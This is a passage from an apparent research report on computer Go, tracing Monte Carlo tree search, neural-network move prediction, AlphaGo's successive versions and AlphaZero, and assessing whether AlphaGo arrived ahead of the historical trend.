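Here n_j is the number of simulations that have tried move j, w_j is how many of those were wins, and n is the total number of simulations across all moves in that position. The first term is the move's success rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries the move more often and slowly grows while it tries others. The programmer chooses the constant c, which sets the size of the bonus.

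Suppose that a program has tried move A 100 times and won 60, and has tried move B 20 times and won 10. The total n is 120, and its natural logarithm is 4.79. With c = 1:

| Move | Success rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60/100 = 0.600 | √(4.79/100) = 0.219 | 0.819 |
| B | 10/20 = 0.500 | √(4.79/20) = 0.489 | 0.989 |

A has the better record, but the program selects B because 20 simulations are too few to rule B out. If B then loses six simulations in a row, its record falls to 10 out of 26 and its total to 0.816. A's total has meanwhile risen slightly to 0.820, so the program returns to A. With a c of 0.2, the program would have selected A from the start, because A's total would have been 0.644 and B's 0.598.

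Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT will find the best move given a large enough c and unlimited simulations, though in practice this may take far longer than any game allows. Coulom's paper came out a few months before theirs and used a different selection rule, which gave each move a share of the simulations according to its estimated chance of being better than the current favourite. Coulom deserves the credit for the tree search itself, and Kocsis and Szepesvári for the simple rule that became standard and the proof behind it.

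### From the small board to the full one

Coulom tested his program, Crazy Stone, on the 9×9 board, and it won the gold medal at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. It was not yet clearly the strongest program. Against GNU Go, a free hand-built program that used about 22 seconds per game, it won 25 percent of its games with four minutes per game, 32 percent with eight minutes and 36 percent with sixteen. The upward trend mattered more than the scores, because extra time had helped earlier Go programs so little. Each match had only 100 games, and the margins reported as 95 percent intervals are about half as wide as they should be, so the trend is weak evidence by itself, but later programs confirmed it.

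Most of Crazy Stone's defeats came from long forced sequences that GNU Go could read but random playouts missed, while its wins came from evaluating the whole board better. Coulom wrote that a global tree search "does not seem reasonable" for the full 19×19 board, but he was proved wrong within two years, partly because he and others improved the playouts. Sylvain Gelly's program MoGo used UCT and replaced purely random moves with moves that fitted small local patterns. It also shared information between branches. If playing a point later in a simulation tended to turn out well, MoGo gave some credit to playing there immediately, so it could estimate the value of 200 moves without trying each one many times.

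Monte Carlo tree search also let Go programs benefit from faster computers, as chess programs had since the 1960s. Many processors can run simulations for the same tree at once. Grace collected tests in which doubling the number of simulations added about 100 rating points in the middle of the range, enough to win about 65 percent of games against the same program running half as many. A sixfold increase added about 260 points, slightly more than the 200 that club-level chess programs gained from a sixfold increase. As in chess, the gains shrank as the programs got stronger.

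UCT did not do the same for chess. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) found that it played chess badly compared with even a shallow minimax search, including when it used a good evaluation function instead of random games. So the lack of an evaluation function for Go can't be the whole reason the two games needed different methods. A likely explanation is that chess positions more often contain a single reply that wins at once, which a minimax search finds immediately but an averaging search is slow to find. The games Coulom's program lost suggest that Go has such traps too, but perhaps not often enough to cancel the method's advantages.

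### The shrinking handicap, 2008 to 2015

MoGo received a nine-stone handicap against the professional Catalin Taranu in March 2008 and lost, but in August it beat Myungwan Kim with the same handicap. The table lists some of the later wins against professionals recorded on computer-go.info, with the minimum amateur rank each implies under the site's handicap conversion.

| Date | Program | Professional | Stones | Implied strength |
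|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 | 1 kyu |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 | about 1 dan |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 6 | about 2 dan |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 | 3½ dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 5 | 4½ dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 | 5½ dan |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | 5½ dan |
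| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 4 | 5½ dan |

A list of wins overstates the programs' strength, because they also lost many games at the same handicaps. Aoba, for example, played the leading programs four times in a little over two years. She lost to Crazy Stone when giving eight stones in September 2008 and seven in December, beat Zen when giving six in November 2009, and lost to Zen at six a year later. John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan who had bet on himself against the programs, won all four even games against The Many Faces of Go in December 2010 but lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012.

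The programs' implied strength rose by more than five stones in the three years and seven months between Kim's game and Takemiya's second, or about one and a half stones a year. It had risen by less than half a stone a year between Handtalk's win in 1997 and Kim's game. Grace's average of about one stone a year over three decades does not show this difference, though the earlier rate depends on the doubtful figure for Handtalk. If Handtalk's real strength was 15 kyu, programs improved about as fast from 1997 to 2008 as they did afterwards.

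Most of the later gain came from better software. MoGo had needed a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores to beat Kim with a nine-stone handicap. Zen beat Takemiya with a four-stone handicap on a cluster of four PCs with 22 cores in total.

After March 2012 the handicap stopped shrinking. Programs and professionals were still closely matched at four stones. Crazy Stone beat Ishida in 2013 and Norimoto Yoda in 2014, but Zen lost to both players at the same events. Nobody arranged a public three-stone game against a professional until 2015. Crazy Stone lost one to Cho that March, and a few months later Zen lost another to Miori Shimosaka, who was only a professional 2 dan.

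Two defeats are weak evidence that progress had stopped, and some progress may have gone unrecorded. In 2014 Zen, given two stones and 6½ extra points, beat an amateur of about 8 dan, which would put it at roughly 6 dan. But in the same year Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in an even match. Progress had clearly slowed from one and a half stones a year, and the programs were still about three stones short of a professional 9 dan. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) judged them "by far weaker than the best human players", even after the gains since 2006.

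### Networks that played without searching

Programmers widely believed by then that the programs lacked Go knowledge to guide the search. A program that could pick out the ten moves most worth considering could search those far more deeply. Several researchers had tried to supply this knowledge by training programs on records of human games to predict an expert's next move. In 2003, a small neural network predicted 25 percent of professional moves, and by 2013 the best system, which used large collections of stone patterns, predicted 41 percent of moves in games between strong amateurs. These systems could help a search but played badly without one.

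In December 2014, two groups published much better results using deep convolutional networks, which had recently transformed image recognition. Such a network applies the same small filters at every point on the board and passes the results through several layers, so later layers can combine information from distant stones. It outputs a probability for each of the 361 points.

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network on about 15 million positions. It predicted 41 percent of moves in professional games, and 44 percent of moves in an online server's games when trained on that server's records. The networks then played whole games, always choosing the most probable move without looking ahead. They won 85 to 91 percent of their games against GNU Go, and 12 to 14 percent against Fuego, a Monte Carlo program given ten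 seconds per move. Clark and Storkey put them at about 4 or 5 kyu, at least as strong as Handtalk had been after years of work by hand.

*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a twelve-layer network trained on 160,000 games from the same server. It predicted 55 percent of the moves, about the same as Aja Huang, one of the researchers and an amateur 6 dan, who predicted 52 percent on a sample. The network beat GNU Go in 97 percent of games. Depth made a large difference. With the same number of filters per layer, a six-layer network won 84 percent of its games and a three-layer network won 62 percent.

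A network can predict expert moves more accurately than another and still play worse. That three-layer network predicted 48 percent of moves, more than Clark and Storkey's, but it won far fewer games against GNU Go. One reason may be that Maddison and colleagues included the most recent moves in their networks' input. Experts often reply near the last move, so this information improves prediction, but a network trained with it can learn to keep playing near the opponent's last move. Clark and Storkey left it out to avoid that.

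The twelve-layer network of Maddison and colleagues was level with the best Monte Carlo programs only when those programs searched much less than they could, although the paper's abstract describes them as level. The network won 47 percent of its games against the program Pachi when Pachi ran 10,000 simulations per move, but only 11 percent when it ran 100,000. Against MoGo with 100,000 simulations, it won 46 percent. These results were still remarkable for a program that did not look even one move ahead.

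The network ranked the expert's move among its top ten 94 percent of the time, which made it a promising guide for a search. But it could evaluate only about 850 positions a second, while the search ran 47,000 simulations a second, so Maddison and colleagues let the search continue and added the network's output to the tree when it was ready. With 100,000 simulations per move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87 percent of games. Huang and David Silver, another of the four researchers, worked at DeepMind, where AlphaGo played Fan Hui ten months later.

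## How did AlphaGo pass the best players within two years?

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but used neural networks to fix the search's two main weaknesses, wasting simulations on poor moves and relying on unreliable playouts to evaluate positions. The first version beat a professional in October 2015. DeepMind replaced nearly every part of it over the next two years, and by the end of 2017 a single method played both Go and chess at a superhuman level.

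### How DeepMind trained the first version

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes three stages of training. The first produced a policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move. The researchers trained this 13-layer network on 29.4 million positions from games between strong amateurs on the KGS server to predict the move the human played in each. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

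The most accurate version of the policy network predicted 57 percent of the moves, but DeepMind used a smaller one that predicted about 55 percent. When the two played each other without looking ahead, the more accurate version won 69 percent of the games. It won only 5 percent when each network guided a search, because it took over eleven times as long to process a position. For playouts, the researchers trained a cruder policy on small patterns of stones. It predicted only 24 percent of moves but took just two millionths of a second to choose a move, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network.

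The second stage was self-play. A copy of the policy network played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made all its moves in that game slightly more probable if it had won and slightly less probable if it had lost. This rewards some bad moves and punishes some good ones, but the errors tend to cancel out over many games. After a day of training, the new network won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The network of Maddison and colleagues had won 11 percent under the same conditions.

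The third stage produced a value network, which takes a position and estimates who will win. Its output runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The researchers first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the self-play network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. Training on these positions made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

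Training the value network took another week. A single evaluation by it was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the self-play network, but took 15,000 times less computation. Go programmers had been looking for an evaluation function like this since the 1960s.

### How the search used the networks

AlphaGo's search grows a tree through repeated simulations, as Crazy Stone's did, but it selects moves differently. At each position in the tree it takes the move a with the highest value of:

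Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, on the same scale from −1 to +1. P(a) is the probability the policy network gives the move. N is the number of simulations that passed through the position, and n(a) is how many of them tried this move. The constant c, which DeepMind set to 5, determines the weight of the second term.

Like the bonus in UCT, the second term favours moves that have had few simulations, but it also depends on how likely an expert would be to play the move. UCT had to try every legal move at least once, and AlphaGo does not. Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position, and that three of its many legal moves have these records:

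| Move | P | Simulations | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | +0.10 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.20 | 15 | +0.05 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The program selects B, which has a slightly worse record than A but has been tried far less often. If the other moves keep similar records, the program will not try C until well over a thousand simulations have passed through the position. The search can therefore ignore most of the roughly 200 legal moves without ruling any out for good.

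When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the value network evaluates the position and the fast policy plays one game from there to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results with equal weight and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path.

The network that imitates humans guides AlphaGo's search, where it worked better than the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a variety of good moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The self-play network contributes indirectly, through a value network trained on its games.

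To measure what each part added, the researchers removed one at a time and had the resulting programs play each other at five seconds per move:

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo on one machine | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without playouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 |
| Zen | 1888 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1517 |

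Removing any one of AlphaGo's three parts lowered its Elo rating by at least 470 points, but every version with two parts was still stronger than Crazy Stone. The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones, though the handicap was slightly smaller than normal because White kept its usual komi.

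### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

The table lists the conditions of AlphaGo's main contests with people. A player who uses up the main time has a few overtime periods and must make each further move within one of them. The later versions ran on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Date | Opponent | Result | Main time and overtime | Hardware |
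|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, formal games | 5–0 | 1 hour, then three periods of 30 seconds | 1,202 ordinary processors, 176 GPUs |
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, informal games | 3–2 | Three periods of 30 seconds | The same |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 2 hours, then three periods of 60 seconds | Many machines, 48 TPUs |
| December 2016 – January 2017 | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 | Mostly three periods of 20 or 30 seconds, with at most a minute of main time | One machine, 4 TPUs |
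| May 2017 | Ke Jie | 3–0 | 3 hours, plus overtime | One machine, 4 TPUs |

Fan Hui was a professional 2 dan and had won the last three European championships, but he ranked only around 600th in the world. He chose the time limits, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. He won two of the informal games, so AlphaGo's full record against him is 8–2. This easily makes AlphaGo human-competitive, but it was not yet clearly stronger than the best professionals. Lee Sedol, one of the most successful players of his generation, judged from the games that AlphaGo played like a top amateur and that he could give it a handicap of a stone or two.

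But Lee was judging an old version. DeepMind kept the result secret until late January 2016 and continued improving the program. The version he played in Seoul had larger networks. Its value network had trained on games that the whole program, including search, played against itself, and these were much better than games played by the policy network alone. The researchers repeated this process several times, so each improved program supplied better games for training the next.

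AlphaGo won the first three games. In the second, it played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Professionals rarely play there so early, because the opponent can secure the points between that line and the edge. Many commentators first thought the move was a mistake but later admired it. A policy network trained on human games presumably gave the move a low probability, so the search must have kept exploring it because the results were good.

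Lee won the fourth game. His 78th move wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre, where AlphaGo seemed to be well ahead. AlphaGo answered badly, its position collapsed over the next few moves, and it eventually resigned. AlphaGo then won the fifth game.

The score doesn't prove that AlphaGo was superhuman in March 2016. A program exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four games out of five about 19 percent of the time, and Ke Jie was ranked above him. Lee also found a position that AlphaGo handled badly, though only once.

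### Master and Ke Jie

At the end of December 2016, an unknown player called Magister, later renamed Master, began beating professionals on an Asian Go server. It won 60 games in a week, including three against Ke Jie and five against Park Junghwan, before DeepMind confirmed that it was a new version of AlphaGo. The games were too fast to count as tournament play, and fast games probably favour a computer. But luck can't explain the result, because even a player who wins 95 percent of games will win 60 in a row only about one time in twenty.

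Ke Jie played the same version in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, this time with hours to think, and lost all three games. He lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The margin is a poor measure of the difference in strength, because AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and will give up points to make a lead safer. Okun, who reported from Wuzhen, wrote that professionals thought the program played slack moves when it was ahead.

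Master needed about a tenth of the computing power that AlphaGo had used against Lee, according to a talk in Wuzhen by David Silver, who led the research. According to Okun's report of the talk, Master ran on one TPU, but the technical paper that followed in October gives four. In either case, AlphaGo had improved greatly between the two matches while using much less hardware during play.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

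The next version learned Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in October 2017, list the main differences between AlphaGo Zero and the versions that had beaten Fan Hui and Lee:

- It starts from random play and learns only from games against itself.
- Its input is just the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. The first AlphaGo also received information such as the number of empty points next to each group.
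- A single network produces both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win.
- The search relies on that network alone and does not play games out to the end.

DeepMind also moved the search inside the training. The first AlphaGo's policy network had improved through games in which it chose moves without looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for every move of every training game, and learns from them as follows:

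1. The current network guides a search of the position, and the program records what share of the simulations went to each move.
2. It picks a move according to those shares and continues to the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's shares, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
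4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 percent, it takes over and generates the next training games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent, but the search finds that it works well and spends 60 percent of its simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 60 percent. The next search starts from this better guess and can look further ahead. The quantity that training reduces is, apart from a small penalty on large network weights:

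(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the share the search gives to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gives to that move. The first term shrinks as the estimate gets closer to the result, and the second is smallest when the probabilities match the shares.

A network can learn from copying a search that it guides because the search combines evaluations of many later positions, so it usually chooses a better move than the network's first guess. The result of each finished game also provides information that doesn't depend on the network's evaluations.

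AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it played that version under the time limits of the Seoul match and won 100–0, running on 4 TPUs while the older version used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. The larger network won 89–11 against Master, which Google DeepMind (2017) identifies as the version that played Ke Jie.

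AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later replaced some of them with its own variations. It learned ladders only late in its training, although human beginners meet them early. A ladder is a simple chase in which one side keeps threatening to capture a group as it runs diagonally across the board.

The lack of human data, which attracted the most attention, explains only part of the gain. Silver and colleagues trained several types of network on the same self-play games to find out how much the design mattered. Using a residual network, a type from image recognition in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, added over 600 rating points. Combining the two networks into one added about another 600.

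Master already had both improvements and the new training method. It differed from AlphaGo Zero mainly in that it started from human games and kept the old input features and playouts. Most of the improvement over the version that played Lee therefore came before DeepMind removed the human games. The researchers also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to imitate human players, and the self-play version beat it within 24 hours of training. These results suggest that imitation alone was too weak, but that starting from human games before self-play did little harm, if any.

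### What the ratings say about human opponents

Silver and colleagues published these ratings for the four versions:

| Version | Rating | Gain over the version before |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 3,144 | – |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 3,739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master (January and May 2017) | 4,858 | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version (October 2017) | 5,185 | 327 |

The ratings predict games between the programs well. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master gave it an expected score of 87 percent, and it scored 89 percent. Predictions for games against people are much less certain. The researchers calculated the ratings from a tournament between the programs, played at five seconds per move, and from the games against Fan Hui and Lee. They say that without the games against people, "self-play bias" would have made the ratings unrealistically high. A program that trains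 against its own earlier versions may become especially good at beating similar programs, and its rating lead will then exaggerate its advantage over other opponents.

The correction helps least at the top of the scale, because the two matches involved only the two oldest versions. The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero is based entirely on games between programs. *Truth from Zero* (2017), an article on a computer-science blog, puts AlphaGo Zero over 1,500 points above the best human player. Taken literally, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 5,600, but no one has played nearly enough games to test this.

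Master's 60 online wins are good evidence that it would win at least 95 percent of such games, which corresponds to a lead of at least about 500 Elo points over its average opponent. That lead is more than enough to call Master superhuman. The published scale puts Master nearly 1,200 points above the best human, which could also be right, but the games against people support only the smaller figure.

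DeepMind also expressed the gains in handicap stones. According to Okun, Silver told the audience in Wuzhen that AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to Zen or Crazy Stone, that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three, and that Master was another three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. He warned that these differences might not convert directly into handicaps against people.

The warning was necessary because the handicaps add up to implausible ranks. Zen and Crazy Stone had reached about amateur 6 dan, so AlphaGo Lee would be at 13 dan and Master at 16. A professional 9 dan is at about 9 on the same scale, so AlphaGo Lee should have been able to give Lee Sedol around four stones, but it lost one of five even games to him. Counting each handicap as one stone less still puts AlphaGo Lee two stones above him, which is hard to believe after that match. The professionals' explanation was that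 AlphaGo gives away points when it is ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may let its opponent catch up. The three-stone figure therefore describes results between versions of AlphaGo, and Master's lead over Ke Jie was probably smaller.

### One method for Go, chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The method needed few changes. The network now estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can be drawn. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did not exploit board symmetry, because chess pawns move in only one direction. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, with almost the same settings.

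In its first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72, a score of 64 percent, or a lead of about 100 rating points. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions. Stockfish also had little memory for the number of processors it was using, had no library of opening moves, and was not the latest version. These objections were fair, and the match left it unclear how much of the lead came from AlphaZero's strength.

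A year later Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with three hours per side and 15 extra seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the main championship for chess engines. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won every match against a newer version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening library, and from the championship's own starting positions.

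The later match addressed the complaints about time, version and openings, but the programs still ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used four TPUs, which Stockfish could not use, and there is no simple way to equalise the two kinds of hardware. However, AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. A modest hardware advantage is unlikely to explain that result.

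AlphaZero's final score of 57 percent in chess corresponds to a lead of about 50 rating points. Frequent draws compress rating differences at this level, but AlphaZero's advance in chess was clearly much smaller than AlphaGo's in Go. Chess engines had already been superhuman for more than a decade. In shogi, where alpha-beta programs had only recently beaten human champions, AlphaZero won 91 percent of its games against the leading program, Elmo. In Go, it won 61 percent against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which was not the strongest version.

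The result still surprised chess programmers, because earlier experiments had found that Monte Carlo tree search played chess badly, even with a good evaluation function. AlphaZero's search probably succeeded because of its policy network. If a position has a single strong reply, a trained network can give that reply a high probability from the start, so the search finds it without running many simulations of weak replies.

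### Days of training, years of research

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and its full chess run lasted nine. Training was this fast partly because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs at once to generate the training games. A single machine with four TPUs, like the one that played the matches, would have needed about a year and three months to generate as many chess games. For Go, where training took 13 days, it would have needed more than 40 years.

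Researchers also have to decide what to train and how before a training run begins. DeepMind tuned the search settings for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run with a network from a preliminary run, then used the three-day network to help tune the search for the 40-day run. Silver and colleagues describe several months of training for AlphaGo Lee, from which they learned how to use complete games played with search as training data.

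Most of the method is older than DeepMind's work on Go. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned from its own games, and in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program reached master level through self-play. Markus Enzenberger tried self-play with a neural network for Go in 1996, but his program played only at a weak amateur level. Coulom introduced the tree search in 2006, and AlphaGo's rule for selecting moves is a variant of one that Christopher Rosin published in 2011. Silver completed a doctoral thesis on learning and search in computer Go in 2009, eight years before AlphaGo Zero learned the game in three days of self-play.

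## Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016, several researchers said it had come about ten years early. That figure came from forecasts, not from measurements of how fast Go programs were improving. Estimates of AlphaGo's lead over the trend in 2015, based on ratings and game results, range from one year to fourteen, and the lower estimates have better support.

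### What people had predicted

The best-known forecast is also the worst. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or "maybe even longer". Hut was an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, not a Go programmer. Thompson and colleagues took his words from a 2016 article that gave the date as 2100 and had a headline about what "AI experts thought".

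Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, was far more optimistic. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years", using the same kind of search as Deep Blue. He calculated that better chips would let a machine examine more than 100 trillion positions a second, about a million times Deep Blue's speed. The program would also save and reuse the results of local fights instead of repeatedly working out which groups would survive.

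AlphaGo beat Ke Jie just within the ten years Hsu had predicted, but it used a learned evaluation and a far smaller search than he expected. His correct date is therefore little evidence that anyone could have dated the event by extrapolating computer speeds. Ten years is also a popular guess. Hsu recalls that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that chess programs would need ten years, and they took forty.

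*AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay Miles Brundage published the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, collects several later forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in the programs' strength and expected them to pass the best humans in four years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten years. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage it would take five years at most.

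| Forecaster | Year of forecast | When a program would beat the best players |
|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | Possible by 2017 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | 2020 at the latest |

Brundage counts Yamashita's forecast as one year off, which assumes that AlphaGo became superhuman in 2016. If the date is 2017 instead, Yamashita's forecast was two years too early and Coulom's was seven years too late.

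Some specialists gave no date for when programs would match the best players. In *Go-bot, Go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) expected this to happen "eventually". They rated programs on the full board as strong amateurs and noted that progress had slowed over the previous few years. They had worked on Fuego, one of the leading programs, so their caution was well informed.

By January 2016 these scattered opinions had become a consensus. On the day of the announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in DeepMind's post *AlphaGo* that experts had predicted at least another ten years. The next day, Conn (2016) gathered reactions for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* Victoria Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, told her that "many experts" had not expected programs to master Go within a decade. In the next paragraph, Conn changed this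 to "most AI researchers".

None of them cited a survey, and Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on the subject. But Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, told Conn that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". Opinion had been divided, and people who expected a quick success got less attention afterwards than those who had been wrong.

### What the handicap games would have predicted

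Anyone could have made a forecast from the public handicap games. MoGo's win over Myungwan Kim in August 2008 put the best programs slightly above 1 kyu on computer-go.info's scale, on which a professional 9 dan ranks as an amateur 9 dan. The table shows the forecasts someone would have made at three later dates by assuming that the average gain since that win would continue.

| Date of forecast | Strength implied by the best win so far | Average gain since August 2008 | Programs reach 9 dan |
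|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 3½ dan | 1.1 stones a year | Mid-2016 |
| March 2012 | 5½ dan | 1.5 stones a year | Mid-2014 |
| March 2015 | 5½ dan | 0.8 stones a year | Mid-2019 |

Zen's two wins against Masaki Takemiya in March 2012 moved the forecast date two years earlier. Three years without a win at a smaller handicap then moved it five years later. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie about three years after the earliest forecast date and two years before the latest. The best player in the world is somewhat stronger than an ordinary 9 dan, so adjusting for this would make all three dates a little later.

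Brundage acknowledges that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated his calculation in 2015. Coulom's guess of ten years was not unreasonable either. It implied that programs would gain about a third of a stone a year, slower than their long-run average but faster than any improvement seen in games since 2012.

### The case for a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, said after the announcement that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He saw it as evidence that new algorithms can produce sudden leaps in ability, even when no program is improving itself. He argued that people learn Go largely by intuition, so a neural network that learned it well might be capturing something basic about how human intelligence works.

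Yudkowsky attributed the ten-year figure to the AlphaGo paper, but DeepMind was comparing the result with what experts had expected. A result can come ten years earlier than experts expected and still be close to the trend if the experts were too pessimistic.

The published ratings give some support to the view that AlphaGo was ahead of the trend. The version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, while Crazy Stone, the strongest of its rivals in DeepMind's tests, was rated 1,929. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s. At that rate, the 1,215-point difference equals more than fourteen years of progress.

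This calculation assumes that a rating point means the same in both sources, which is probably wrong. DeepMind rated the programs mainly from games against each other. Thompson and colleagues inferred most programs' ranks from their human opponents and the handicaps, then turned the ranks into points with the European Go Federation's conversion. But at the top of their scale they give AlphaGo Zero 5,135 points, which seems to come from DeepMind's rating of 5,185, so their average seems to combine two scales.

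### Hardware and staff

Brundage agreed that AlphaGo was impressive but thought people were exaggerating how sudden it was. Other programs had already begun to improve quickly by using neural networks. Facebook's darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months and held a solid 5 dan on the KGS server. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range there in January 2016. DeepMind compared AlphaGo with older programs, which left out this recent progress.

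AlphaGo also had much more behind it than its rivals. Brundage puts its team at 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two on Facebook's program. AlphaGo could run on up to 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 GPUs, while he found no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. To separate better methods from better equipment, he looked at how AlphaGo performed on different hardware:

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Rating |
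|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly fewer than 48 | None | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version tested | 48 | 1 | About 2,200 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,144 |

With a single GPU, AlphaGo was rated about 270 points above Crazy Stone. Brundage calls that rating only slightly higher, but a player with a 270-point lead should win about 83 percent of games. The lead was still less than a quarter of the full version's, and Brundage thinks the newest version of Zen may have closed it.

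The gains from hardware also shrank quickly. Going from one GPU to eight added about 690 points, probably because a single GPU could not evaluate positions fast enough for the search. Going from 8 to 176 GPUs, with 25 times as many CPUs, added only about 250 points, or roughly 190 for each tenfold increase. Even so, adding hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional strength.

Brundage made his own forecast by extending the relationship between hardware and rating from two seconds of thinking time per move to about five minutes. This gave a rating near 3,500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. The method assumes constant returns, but even the lower return of 190 points per tenfold increase gives about the same figure. He also expected DeepMind to have improved the program since October, and concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. AlphaGo won 4–1, and DeepMind later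 rated the version that played at 3,739.

Hardware does not fully explain AlphaGo's strength. The largest version of Facebook's program used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on one machine, although it had only 8 CPUs. It was still no stronger than the best older programs, judging by its rank on KGS. A likely reason is that it had no equivalent of AlphaGo's value network.

Master provides stronger evidence for better methods, since it was far stronger than the version that beat Lee while using about a tenth of the computing power during games. Brundage could not have known this in March 2016. The comparison leaves out training, and a program can need little hardware during a game after using a great deal in training.

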